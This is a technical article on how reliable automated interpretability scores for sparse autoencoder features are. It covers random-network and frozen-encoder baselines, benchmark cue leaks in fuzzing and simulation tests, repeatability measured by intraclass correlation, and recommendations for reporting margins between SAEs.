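### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

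Heap and colleagues ran this check on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models. The versions differ in their weights and token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | trained |
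| Fully re-randomized | random, as above | random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | the model's own starting values | the model's own starting values |
| Noise control | trained | new random numbers at every occurrence of a token |

For each SAE they sampled 100 features, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near an AUROC of 0.5. The results were similar when the researchers scored by detection, and when they trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models.

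The noise control shows that the scorer doesn't rate every feature as interpretable. It is a poor test of the trained weights, though, because the trained layers receive input unlike any in their training.

The trained models could still have a small advantage that this experiment missed, even though the results overlap. If individual features' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, two averages of 100 features must differ by about 0.04 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But people who cite a high score as evidence of learning assume that trained models have a large advantage.

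The score also barely changed with the quality of the SAE. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Heap and colleagues trained some very small SAEs, with only twice as many features as activation dimensions and four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their features scored about the same.

### What the random features respond to

Many of the random networks' features respond to a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". One feature responds to the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov", and another to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described the "Stark" feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so the feature was clearer than its explanation.

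Token entropy rises with depth in the trained models and tends to be lower in the random ones, a difference that the average fuzzing score does not show. Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against the fuzzing score for individual features of the largest model. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. This relation was weaker in the trained version, where some features had both high entropy and a high score. Those features respond to many different tokens, but a description can still predict when they respond, as one would expect if they represented abstract concepts.

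A trained model and a random network can have the same average interpretability score even if their features differ. Suppose half of the trained model's features respond to single tokens and score 0.9, and the other half respond to broader concepts and score 0.7. Suppose also that three quarters of the random network's features respond to single tokens and score 0.9, and the rest are incoherent and score 0.5, so both averages are 0.80.

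### Why random networks preserve the structure of text

Text already contains sparse structure, since any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose a vector $x$ combines a few active items from a long list $z$, plus some noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same items in $z$ are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network preserved this structure. The network may also have added to it, since unstructured input came out almost as sparse as structured input. They don't determine whether preserving or adding structure matters more in language models.

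One could use this explanation to defend the scores by arguing that the features really are interpretable. Anyone shown the examples for "papers" would see the pattern at once, so a high score is correct. On this view, the mistake is to infer that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may be faithfully capturing a simple computation that even random networks perform.

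The reply is convincing, so researchers can still use scores to choose reliable labels for a search tool. But they need a comparison with a random network before citing a high average score as evidence that an SAE has uncovered a model's learned concepts.

### Where trained and random networks did separate

Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random models. According to Heap and colleagues, the automated scores that Bricken and colleagues used distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Model size may be part of the reason. In the Pythia experiments, random versions of the smaller models had relatively low scores, and the gap narrowed in larger models. But the paper describes even the smallest model's results as similar across versions, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

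The other study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), used models that predict moves in transcripts of chess and Othello games. The chess model learned from 16 million human games. SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way a word like "serendipitous" is.

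Another, simpler difference is that a chess transcript lists moves, so a model has to work out from all the earlier moves which piece stands on a given square. The token "papers", by contrast, already identifies what the "papers" feature responds to. Random networks should therefore do well when the concept is visible in the current token, and badly when the model has to compute it from context. Tests of whether features separate the senses of a word, like PS-Eval, would be a good way to check this in language models.

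### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

A random network is one kind of null baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones:

| Baseline | What stays random | What the SAE still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | each feature's direction | when each feature is active |
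| Soft-frozen decoder | each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | when each feature is active, and part of its direction |
| Frozen encoder | the pattern that activates each feature | the activation threshold and each feature's direction |

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o mini described each of 200 features and then classified 50 activating and 50 non-activating sequences. On Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the soft-frozen version (the results section gives 0.88). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

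That conclusion may be right, but the soft-frozen result is weak evidence for it. The score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines randomize the decoder, which the score does not measure, and leave the encoder free to learn.

The directions aren't very random either. A direction $d$ of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $s$ can be written as

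$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $s$. The part along $u$ has 60% of the length of $d$, and training can choose it freely. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that is unrelated to its start, nearly 29 standard deviations above what chance would give.

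Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by calculating that the probability that a given concept has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. The baseline therefore almost certainly can't represent the concept's direction exactly, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to be useful. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which still leaves up to 31% of the length free, they reported other measures but no interpretability scores.

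The frozen encoder is the stricter test, because it fixes the activation patterns that the score measures. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even if all of those had scored 1 and all the others 0.7, the average would be 0.79, well below the fully trained SAE's 0.90, so training the encoder improves the score. But a judge who guessed on 100 sequences would almost never exceed 0.7, so a sizeable minority of the random activation patterns can be described.

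The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs on other measures also needs qualification. In sparse probing, where a simple classifier uses a few features to recognise something such as the language of a text, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. In causal editing, which changes one fact in the model's output while leaving others alone, the best baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72. But the best baseline was the frozen decoder in probing and the soft-frozen decoder in editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.66 in probing. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The interpretability scores come from a single run, with no significance test.

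Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data generated from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

### Themes that hold in only one collection of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) helps explain why random activation patterns can look meaningful. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. They did the same for random directions in the activation space and for random sets of sentences.

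| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

BERT places sentences with similar content close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a theme even if the direction represents nothing. A random-network baseline would not reveal this problem, because this clustering comes from training. Detecting it requires a baseline of random directions in the trained network.

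The themes also changed with the text. In questions from Quora, one neuron responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top sentences described dated historical events, and in novels they described characters handling objects such as documents and business cards. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

Automated scores can repeat this mistake. If the explainer and the scorer are both given only Quora questions, "questions about the meaning of songs" may predict the neuron's activity very well, and only a test on a second collection of text would show that the explanation fails elsewhere. SAE features may be less vulnerable than BERT's sentence-level neurons, because they are usually inactive and respond to particular tokens, but no experiment described here measures the difference.

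Some of the patterns in BERT did carry over from one text collection to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, and of 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce about 1.7% in a single collection and far fewer in all four. So BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but the top examples from one collection are a poor way to find them.

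### Word lists from shuffled matrices

Scores based on the tokens a feature promotes can also rise without any gain in meaning. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) studied two ways of converting a vector inside a language model into a list of tokens. The "logit lens" multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, as described earlier. The "tuned lens" first applies a learned transformation that adapts the vector to the final layer's format.

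To score a list, they averaged the cosine similarities of its tokens' embeddings. They scored lists from the model's own weight matrices and from copies with the entries shuffled at random. For one type of matrix in a small Pythia model, the average scores were:

| | Real matrix | Shuffled matrix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Tuned lens | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.010 |

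The tuned lens doubled the real matrix's score but more than doubled the shuffled matrix's, so the difference between them narrowed slightly. The real matrix's higher score is therefore not evidence of better interpretability. The learned transformation probably pushes any vector, meaningful or not, towards tokens that resemble one another.

For this reason, Belrose and colleagues warn against comparing the raw scores. They also state that the margin over shuffled matrices was consistently larger with the tuned lens, but it was larger in only five of their eight comparisons.

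In the matrices with plotted scores, most vectors were no more interpretable than random ones, but a minority scored much higher. Some features can therefore be clearly better than chance even when the average margin is near zero.

### Features that miss cases of their apparent concept

A feature with coherent examples and a good explanation can still have low sensitivity, like the Arabic-script feature that is inactive on "al-". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave 15 activating examples of a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and asked for ten new texts like them. Their sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. The prompt doesn't include a description of the feature, so a bad description can't lower the score.

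They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Across all 2,061 features tested, the correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that is active on 70% of suitable texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but 0.2 or less only about 0.2% of the time, so the 23 worst cases are much stronger evidence.

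The new texts might also have missed the concept. To check, the researchers gave annotators texts that had failed to activate a highly interpretable feature, mixed with real activating examples and unrelated texts. The annotators called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the features didn't activate on texts that did express the concept.

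The study excluded SAE features that had fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens or that often became inactive when the examples were shortened. This removed 79% of the sample, so the 6% figure may not apply to rare features or those that need long contexts.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. A feature for mathematics may be inactive on text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. Wider SAEs, which have more of these specific features, had lower average sensitivity. Detection with random negatives seldom reveals this problem, as with other explanations that are too broad.

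### Interpretable features and steering

SAEs with higher interpretability scores do tend to have higher steering scores, but the association is modest. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42 for the Kendall correlation of 0.30 mentioned earlier. It is therefore also a mistake to infer that interpretable features must be good for controlling a model.

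The correlation also depends on how sparse the SAE is. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 features active per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, though with only 15 SAEs in each group, the negative value could easily be due to chance. A link found in sparse SAEs therefore may not hold in dense ones.

A language model assigns the steering score based on whether the altered output expresses the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. Choosing features by how much they change the steered model's next-token probabilities improved steering scores by about 53% over the best existing selection method. People who want to steer a model should therefore test how features affect its output and use interpretability scores only to find candidates.

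### Which baselines to run

The right baseline depends on the claim:

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The network learned these features | an SAE trained on the same network with random weights |
| The SAE found better activation patterns than chance would | an SAE with a frozen encoder, on the trained network |
| The tokens a feature promotes belong together | vectors from shuffled weight matrices |
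| A new type of network has clearer neurons | an ordinary network of the same width, and one with the same performance |

Everything else should stay the same, including the text, the SAE's settings, the explainer and the scorer. Random weights that match the mean and variance of the trained weights are a better choice than the model's starting values. In the Pythia experiments, the matched networks resembled the trained model more closely on several measures, so they are a harder baseline to beat. Keeping the trained embeddings makes it possible to test what the later layers add to them.

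A noise control is also worth running. If its score is clearly above chance, the test items probably contain cues that reveal the answer.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend running all three frozen baselines with several random seeds and reporting each measure separately. A researcher with time for only one baseline should choose the frozen encoder. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on a single A100 GPU, which is a modest amount of compute for a model of that size.

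Two of the false positives need extra tests instead of a random baseline. Scoring the same explanations again on text from a different source can catch themes that hold in only one collection. Generating new examples and measuring sensitivity can catch features that miss many cases. Both tests take little enough compute to run on a random sample of a few hundred features.

### How to report the margin

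*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is a good model for the basic table. It introduces a network designed to have interpretable neurons and reports a detection-style accuracy of 0.866 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.91). For comparison, it lists guessing (0.500), an ordinary network with the same performance (0.605) and one with the same width (0.667). Readers can see that greater width accounts for some of the improvement but not all. The table lacks an untrained version of the new network, which would show how much of the remaining gain comes from training.

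A single number can summarise such a comparison. If $S$ is the score, $B$ the baseline's score and $c$ the chance level, then

$$\frac{B-c}{S-c}$$

is the share of the above-chance score that the baseline also achieves:

| Comparison | Score | Baseline | Baseline's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained SAE and soft-frozen decoder | 0.90 | 0.88 | 95% |
| Fully trained SAE and frozen encoder | 0.90 | at most 0.79 | at most 73% |
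| *Sparse Transformer* and ordinary network of equal width | 0.866 | 0.667 | 46% |

The margin needs an estimate of uncertainty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's interpretability test five times on one SAE with different random seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.004. He calculates that a difference between two SAEs, each scored once, is reliable only if it exceeds about 3.93 standard deviations, or 0.016.

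That threshold covers only the noise from repeating the test, and retraining an SAE adds more. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs on this test, each trained from three seeds, differences between seeds and between stages of training mostly obscured any difference between the designs. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several SAE seeds and several random networks.

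Detecting a margin of 0.02 also takes about 430 features from each system, given the standard deviation of 0.15 assumed earlier.

Reports should break scores down by entropy as well as averaging them, since trained and random networks may differ mainly in their broader features. For example, a trained model and its random version might both score 0.90 on features with less than 1 bit of entropy, while on features with more than 3 bits the trained model scores 0.75 and the random one 0.55. The second comparison is much better evidence of learned abstraction, provided there are enough features in each group.

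It also helps to report the share of trained features that score above the baseline's 95th percentile. If the two systems are equally interpretable, this share will be about 5%. If it is 20%, the trained system has a group of unusually clear features, even if the two average scores are almost the same.

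## How much of a score comes from the test set-up

Two research groups can score the same feature with the same method and still use different text, different examples and different language models. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and changed one thing at a time:

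- the text: a mixed collection called the Pile, cleaned web pages, Wikipedia or computer code
- the draw: five random sets of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, and each experiment aimed for about 250 features. A separate comparison changed only the design of the SAE.

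### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from lasting differences between features, as opposed to changes between test runs. If every feature has $k$ scores, the simplest version is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{B-W}{B+(k-1)\,W}$$

Here $B$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores, and $W$ is the variance of a single feature's scores, averaged over the features. The table gives three invented cases, each with three features and two draws.

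| Case | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features differ widely | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Features are nearly alike | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0 |
| Every score rises in the second draw | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.70 | −0.60 |

In the top row, $B$ is 0.18 and $W$ is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.175 / 0.185, or about 0.95. The middle row has the same changes of 0.1 between draws, but its ICC is 0 because the features hardly differ. A low ICC can therefore mean that the test is noisy or that the features are about equally good. Similarly, choosing participants who differ more in age can raise the ICC in brain-scan research, according to *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*.

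In the bottom row, the features keep their order, but the ICC is negative because this version treats the shift between runs as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise against using this version when whole runs shift up or down. A "consistency" version ignores such shifts and would give 1 here. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten versions and ask researchers to state which one they used.

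### Which choices changed the scores

These are the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found, with the value for Pythia-160M before the slash and the value for Apertus-8B after it. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
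| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the steadiest score overall, though it was poor across texts and draws. Simulation changed little with paraphrasing but was close to zero across draws. Fuzzing was poor in every row, although it was steadier than the others across draws.

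For one Pythia feature, the explainer produced the same description in three of the five draws, beginning "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. Since the explanation was the same, the differences in the simulation scores must come from the passages in the test. Checking that explanations stay similar between runs therefore doesn't show that the scores are stable.

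Which features score highest also depends on the draw. For simulation, the top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

A low ICC across texts is less worrying, because a feature for computer code may really be clearer in code than in Wikipedia articles.

### Shifts that affected every feature

The ICCs for draws need some correction. Simulation scores for Pythia averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. If the scores had varied by chance independently for each of the 239 features, these averages would have differed by only about 0.02. The averages for Apertus followed nearly the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. The pattern probably came from something all the features shared, such as a random seed that picked the same ranks in the same order from every feature's list.

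This is the situation in which the simple ICC misleads. Liljequist and colleagues show that it then estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2 - \sigma_d^2/k}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2 - \sigma_d^2/k}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance between features, $\sigma_d^2$ the variance between whole draws and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining noise. For Pythia, the published averages give a $\sigma_d^2$ of about 0.057, and the spread within each draw gives about 0.072 for $\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2$. An ICC of −0.02 then implies a $\sigma_f^2$ of about 0.009. The consistency version is 0.009 / 0.072, or about 0.12. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for Apertus. Simulation was therefore still unrepeatable in this test, but researchers who score two SAEs with the same seeds can cancel much of the shift.

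### Set-up compared with SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation came from each choice. The design of the SAE accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. The exception was detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. Text and draw together usually accounted for most of the rest. These shares leave out the differences between features and compare four choices with one, so the ranking of the shares matters more than the exact percentages.

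In the comparison of designs on Apertus, one SAE averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged 0.62. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, although the paper describes all the design effects there as small. But the first SAE averaged only 0.62 in the comparison of explainers, with the same text, explainer and scorer. Something else in the set-up changed its score by 0.08, as much as the apparent difference between designs.

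### Scoring well without reading the explanation

A flaw present in every version of a test adds no variation, so the ICC can't detect it. Chen searched for such flaws by writing simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the text. If one of these rules scores well, a high score from a language model isn't by itself evidence that the explanation is good.

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for GPT-2 small are the clearest case. Chen examined 1,001 runs on 500 features. A rule that only counts the marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

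The run for feature 24047 shows how this is possible. It has 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones, and the program marks them in different ways:

1. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. For this feature, only one token ever qualifies, so every activating passage has one mark.
2. A non-activating passage has no activations to mark, so the program needs a number. It counts all the active tokens in the activating passages, including weak ones, takes the average and rounds up. Here the result is 2.
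3. It then places two marks in each non-activating passage. It resets its random seed each time, so the marks always fall in the same two positions.

If a passage has activations of 10 and 1, both tokens count as active but only one gets a mark. The rule "answer yes unless there are two marks" is right on all 25 passages. Across the GPT-2 runs, non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones averaged 1.9.

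This rule requires the number of marks in the non-activating passages. Chen also tried a rule that doesn't require it, which answers yes if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in its run. In a test with the rule and analysis preregistered, it scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for another model, Gemma-2-2B, the comparison was too uncertain to show which did better.

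Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. The rebuilt program reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs examined, which makes an error in the marks unlikely.

The current version of delphi has a similar flaw. In Chen's reconstruction of its code, every non-activating passage has a mark on the 25th of its 32 tokens, while only 4.3% of activating passages do. A rule that checks only this position scores 0.978. SAEBench avoids the problem because its judge sees passages without marks.

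### Cues from position and order

Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and the program centres them on the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating passages. A "simulation" that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all the others has an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

Chen derives what such a rule should score. If every passage is active only on its centre token, the correlation is

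$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens at the centre (1/17 here) and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the peaks divided by their average. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, the rule scores 0.89. Nothing in the formula depends on the explanation.

Another cue comes from mixing strongly activating passages with random ones, as Bills and colleagues did in their simulation tests. The released files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for all the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see this order, but the result shows that a method can score 0.160 without being able to tell which token in a passage activates the neuron.

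Chen splits the correlation into two parts, one for finding the right tokens within a passage and one for finding the right passages:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat s)}\;r_w + \sqrt{s\,\hat s}\;r_b$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages. $s$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat s$ is the same share for the predictions. The second term isn't an error, because identifying the right passages counts as success if the explanation made it possible. Reporting $r_w$ beside the total shows whether the scorer can also find the right tokens within them.

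### Whether the cues change conclusions

A language model may not use an available cue. Chen checked this by giving non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as activating ones. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, fell by only 0.001, so this model had been reading the text. The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied partly on position. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark, although those passages may also have been harder.

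Chen then ran a preregistered test of whether the position cue changes the ranking of features. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred passages and on new passages cut at random points. Chen would count the ranking as damaged if Jev's scores on the centred passages agreed more closely with the ninth-token rule than with its own scores on the new passages.

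That did not happen. The Spearman correlation was 0.51 with the rule and 0.73 with the new passages. The rankings could still be wrong, because the test may be too weak to detect damage. Chen planted an artificial position cue in the data, and the test missed it in all 200 trials for each setting. But the cue had barely changed the ranking, so there was little to detect.

Passage length had a clearer effect. In a further experiment, Jev scored 0.084 higher on 17-token passages than on 64-token ones, while centring the passages made almost no difference. Simulation scores from passages of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

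### Fuzzing agrees with people but doesn't repeat well

In the comparison by Paulo and Belrose, fuzzing agreed with people better than detection did, but in the repeatability study, detection was more consistent than fuzzing. Both results can be right because the two fuzzing tests differed greatly in quality.

A score's correlation with human ratings can't exceed the square root of the score's repeatability. Fuzzing's repeatability across draws, measured by ICC, was 0.35 for Pythia, which would limit the correlation to 0.59, and 0.16 for Apertus, which would limit it to 0.40. In the two versions of the human study, fuzzing's correlations were 0.69 and 0.77, which require a repeatability of at least 0.48 and 0.59. The fuzzing scores in that study must have been more repeatable, unless the correlations were high by chance.

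The likely reason is that fuzzing barely worked in the repeatability study. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, where guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues report 0.55 for an SAE with random starting weights. If nearly all features score close to chance, their scores have few differences to repeat, as in the middle row of the invented example. These results are a good reason to distrust fuzzing scores near 0.55, but only a weak reason to distrust fuzzing on features whose scores vary widely.

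A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The number of letters in an explanation is the same in every draw of test passages, but it has little to do with how interpretable the feature is. Detection scores can likewise be steady but reflect a passage's topic, while people pay attention to the marked tokens. The two scores are still fairly strongly correlated (0.74 across 800 explanations in the data from Paulo and colleagues).

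The human study does not show whether cues from the marks contributed to the fuzzing test's agreement with people. Features that are active on a single token may be easier for people to understand, and they may also produce more revealing marks. Repeating the fuzzing test on the same features with matched marks would test this.

### How to run a more reliable test

1. Keep everything except the SAE the same, including the text, passage length, number and source of non-activating passages, explainer, scorer and random seeds.
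2. Match the marks in fuzzing. Take the pattern of marks from each activating passage and use it on one non-activating passage of the same length. If the activating passages have marks on token 9, tokens 9 and 10, and token 4, the non-activating ones get exactly those patterns. Any rule that reads only the marks then scores exactly 0.5.
3. Cut passages at random points for simulation, so that the peak can fall anywhere. When Chen did this, the centre-token rule fell to 0.003. Calculate the activations with the beginning-of-sequence token if the SAE's training data included it.
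4. Score every feature again with another feature's explanation. The result should be close to chance. On Chen's randomly cut passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of its score depended on the explanation.
5. Repeat the test with at least five draws, and report the ICC for both agreement and consistency.
6. Report the best explanation-free rule beside each score. For fuzzing, try the number of marks and the position of each mark. For simulation, try the centre token and the order of the passages.

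These checks can greatly change what a score means. In Chen's rerun, Llama's fuzzing score was 0.86 both before and after matching the marks. A rule that didn't use the text scored higher than Llama before matching but only at chance afterward, so the second 0.86 was much stronger evidence that Llama had used the text.

The ICC also shows how many draws a researcher needs. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $k$ draws has a repeatability of

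$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

A score with an ICC of 0.35 needs 6 draws to reach 0.75, one with 0.18 needs 14, and one with 0.12 needs 22. For the least stable scores, putting more passages in each test or choosing another score is usually better than adding draws. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning and checking that the top features from different draws overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

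A paper should describe its test in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it, not just name the benchmark. SAEBench's description lists four activating passages and ten random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same pipeline but describe twelve passages chosen for their activation and two random ones. One description may have the numbers the wrong way round. If both are accurate, a judge that always answers "no" would score 0.71 on the first version and about 0.14 on the second.

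### A gap of 0.03 between two SAEs

Paulo and colleagues scored two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B by fuzzing. The median score was 0.76 for the SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for the one with 16,000. Chen later rebuilt a test for the same pair and used Llama 3.1 70B to score about 190 features from each SAE.

| Measurement | Gap in favour of the wider SAE |
|---|---|
| Published medians | +0.03 |
| Rule that counts marks | −0.028 |
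| New scores, original marks | −0.025 (−0.056 to 0.008) |
| New scores, matched marks | −0.021 (−0.052 to 0.011) |

The marks don't explain the published gap. The counting rule does better on the narrower SAE, so a scorer that relied on it would have made the gap smaller. And matching the marks changed the new gap by only 0.004.

But the new scores favour the narrower SAE, and both intervals include zero. The choice of features, explanations and passages was enough to reverse the sign of the difference. Changing the text can have an equally large effect. In the repeatability study, the average detection score of a single Pythia SAE was 0.655 on the Pile and 0.688 on computer code.

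Gaps between SAEs' scores can also arise by chance. The width of the intervals implies that individual features' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16. A study would need about 450 features from each SAE to detect a true gap of 0.03 four times out of five.

A researcher choosing between these two SAEs should therefore treat them as tied on fuzzing. A gap of 0.03 would be more convincing if it came from at least 450 features per SAE, had the same sign across several draws and on a second collection of text, and disappeared when the explanations were shuffled.
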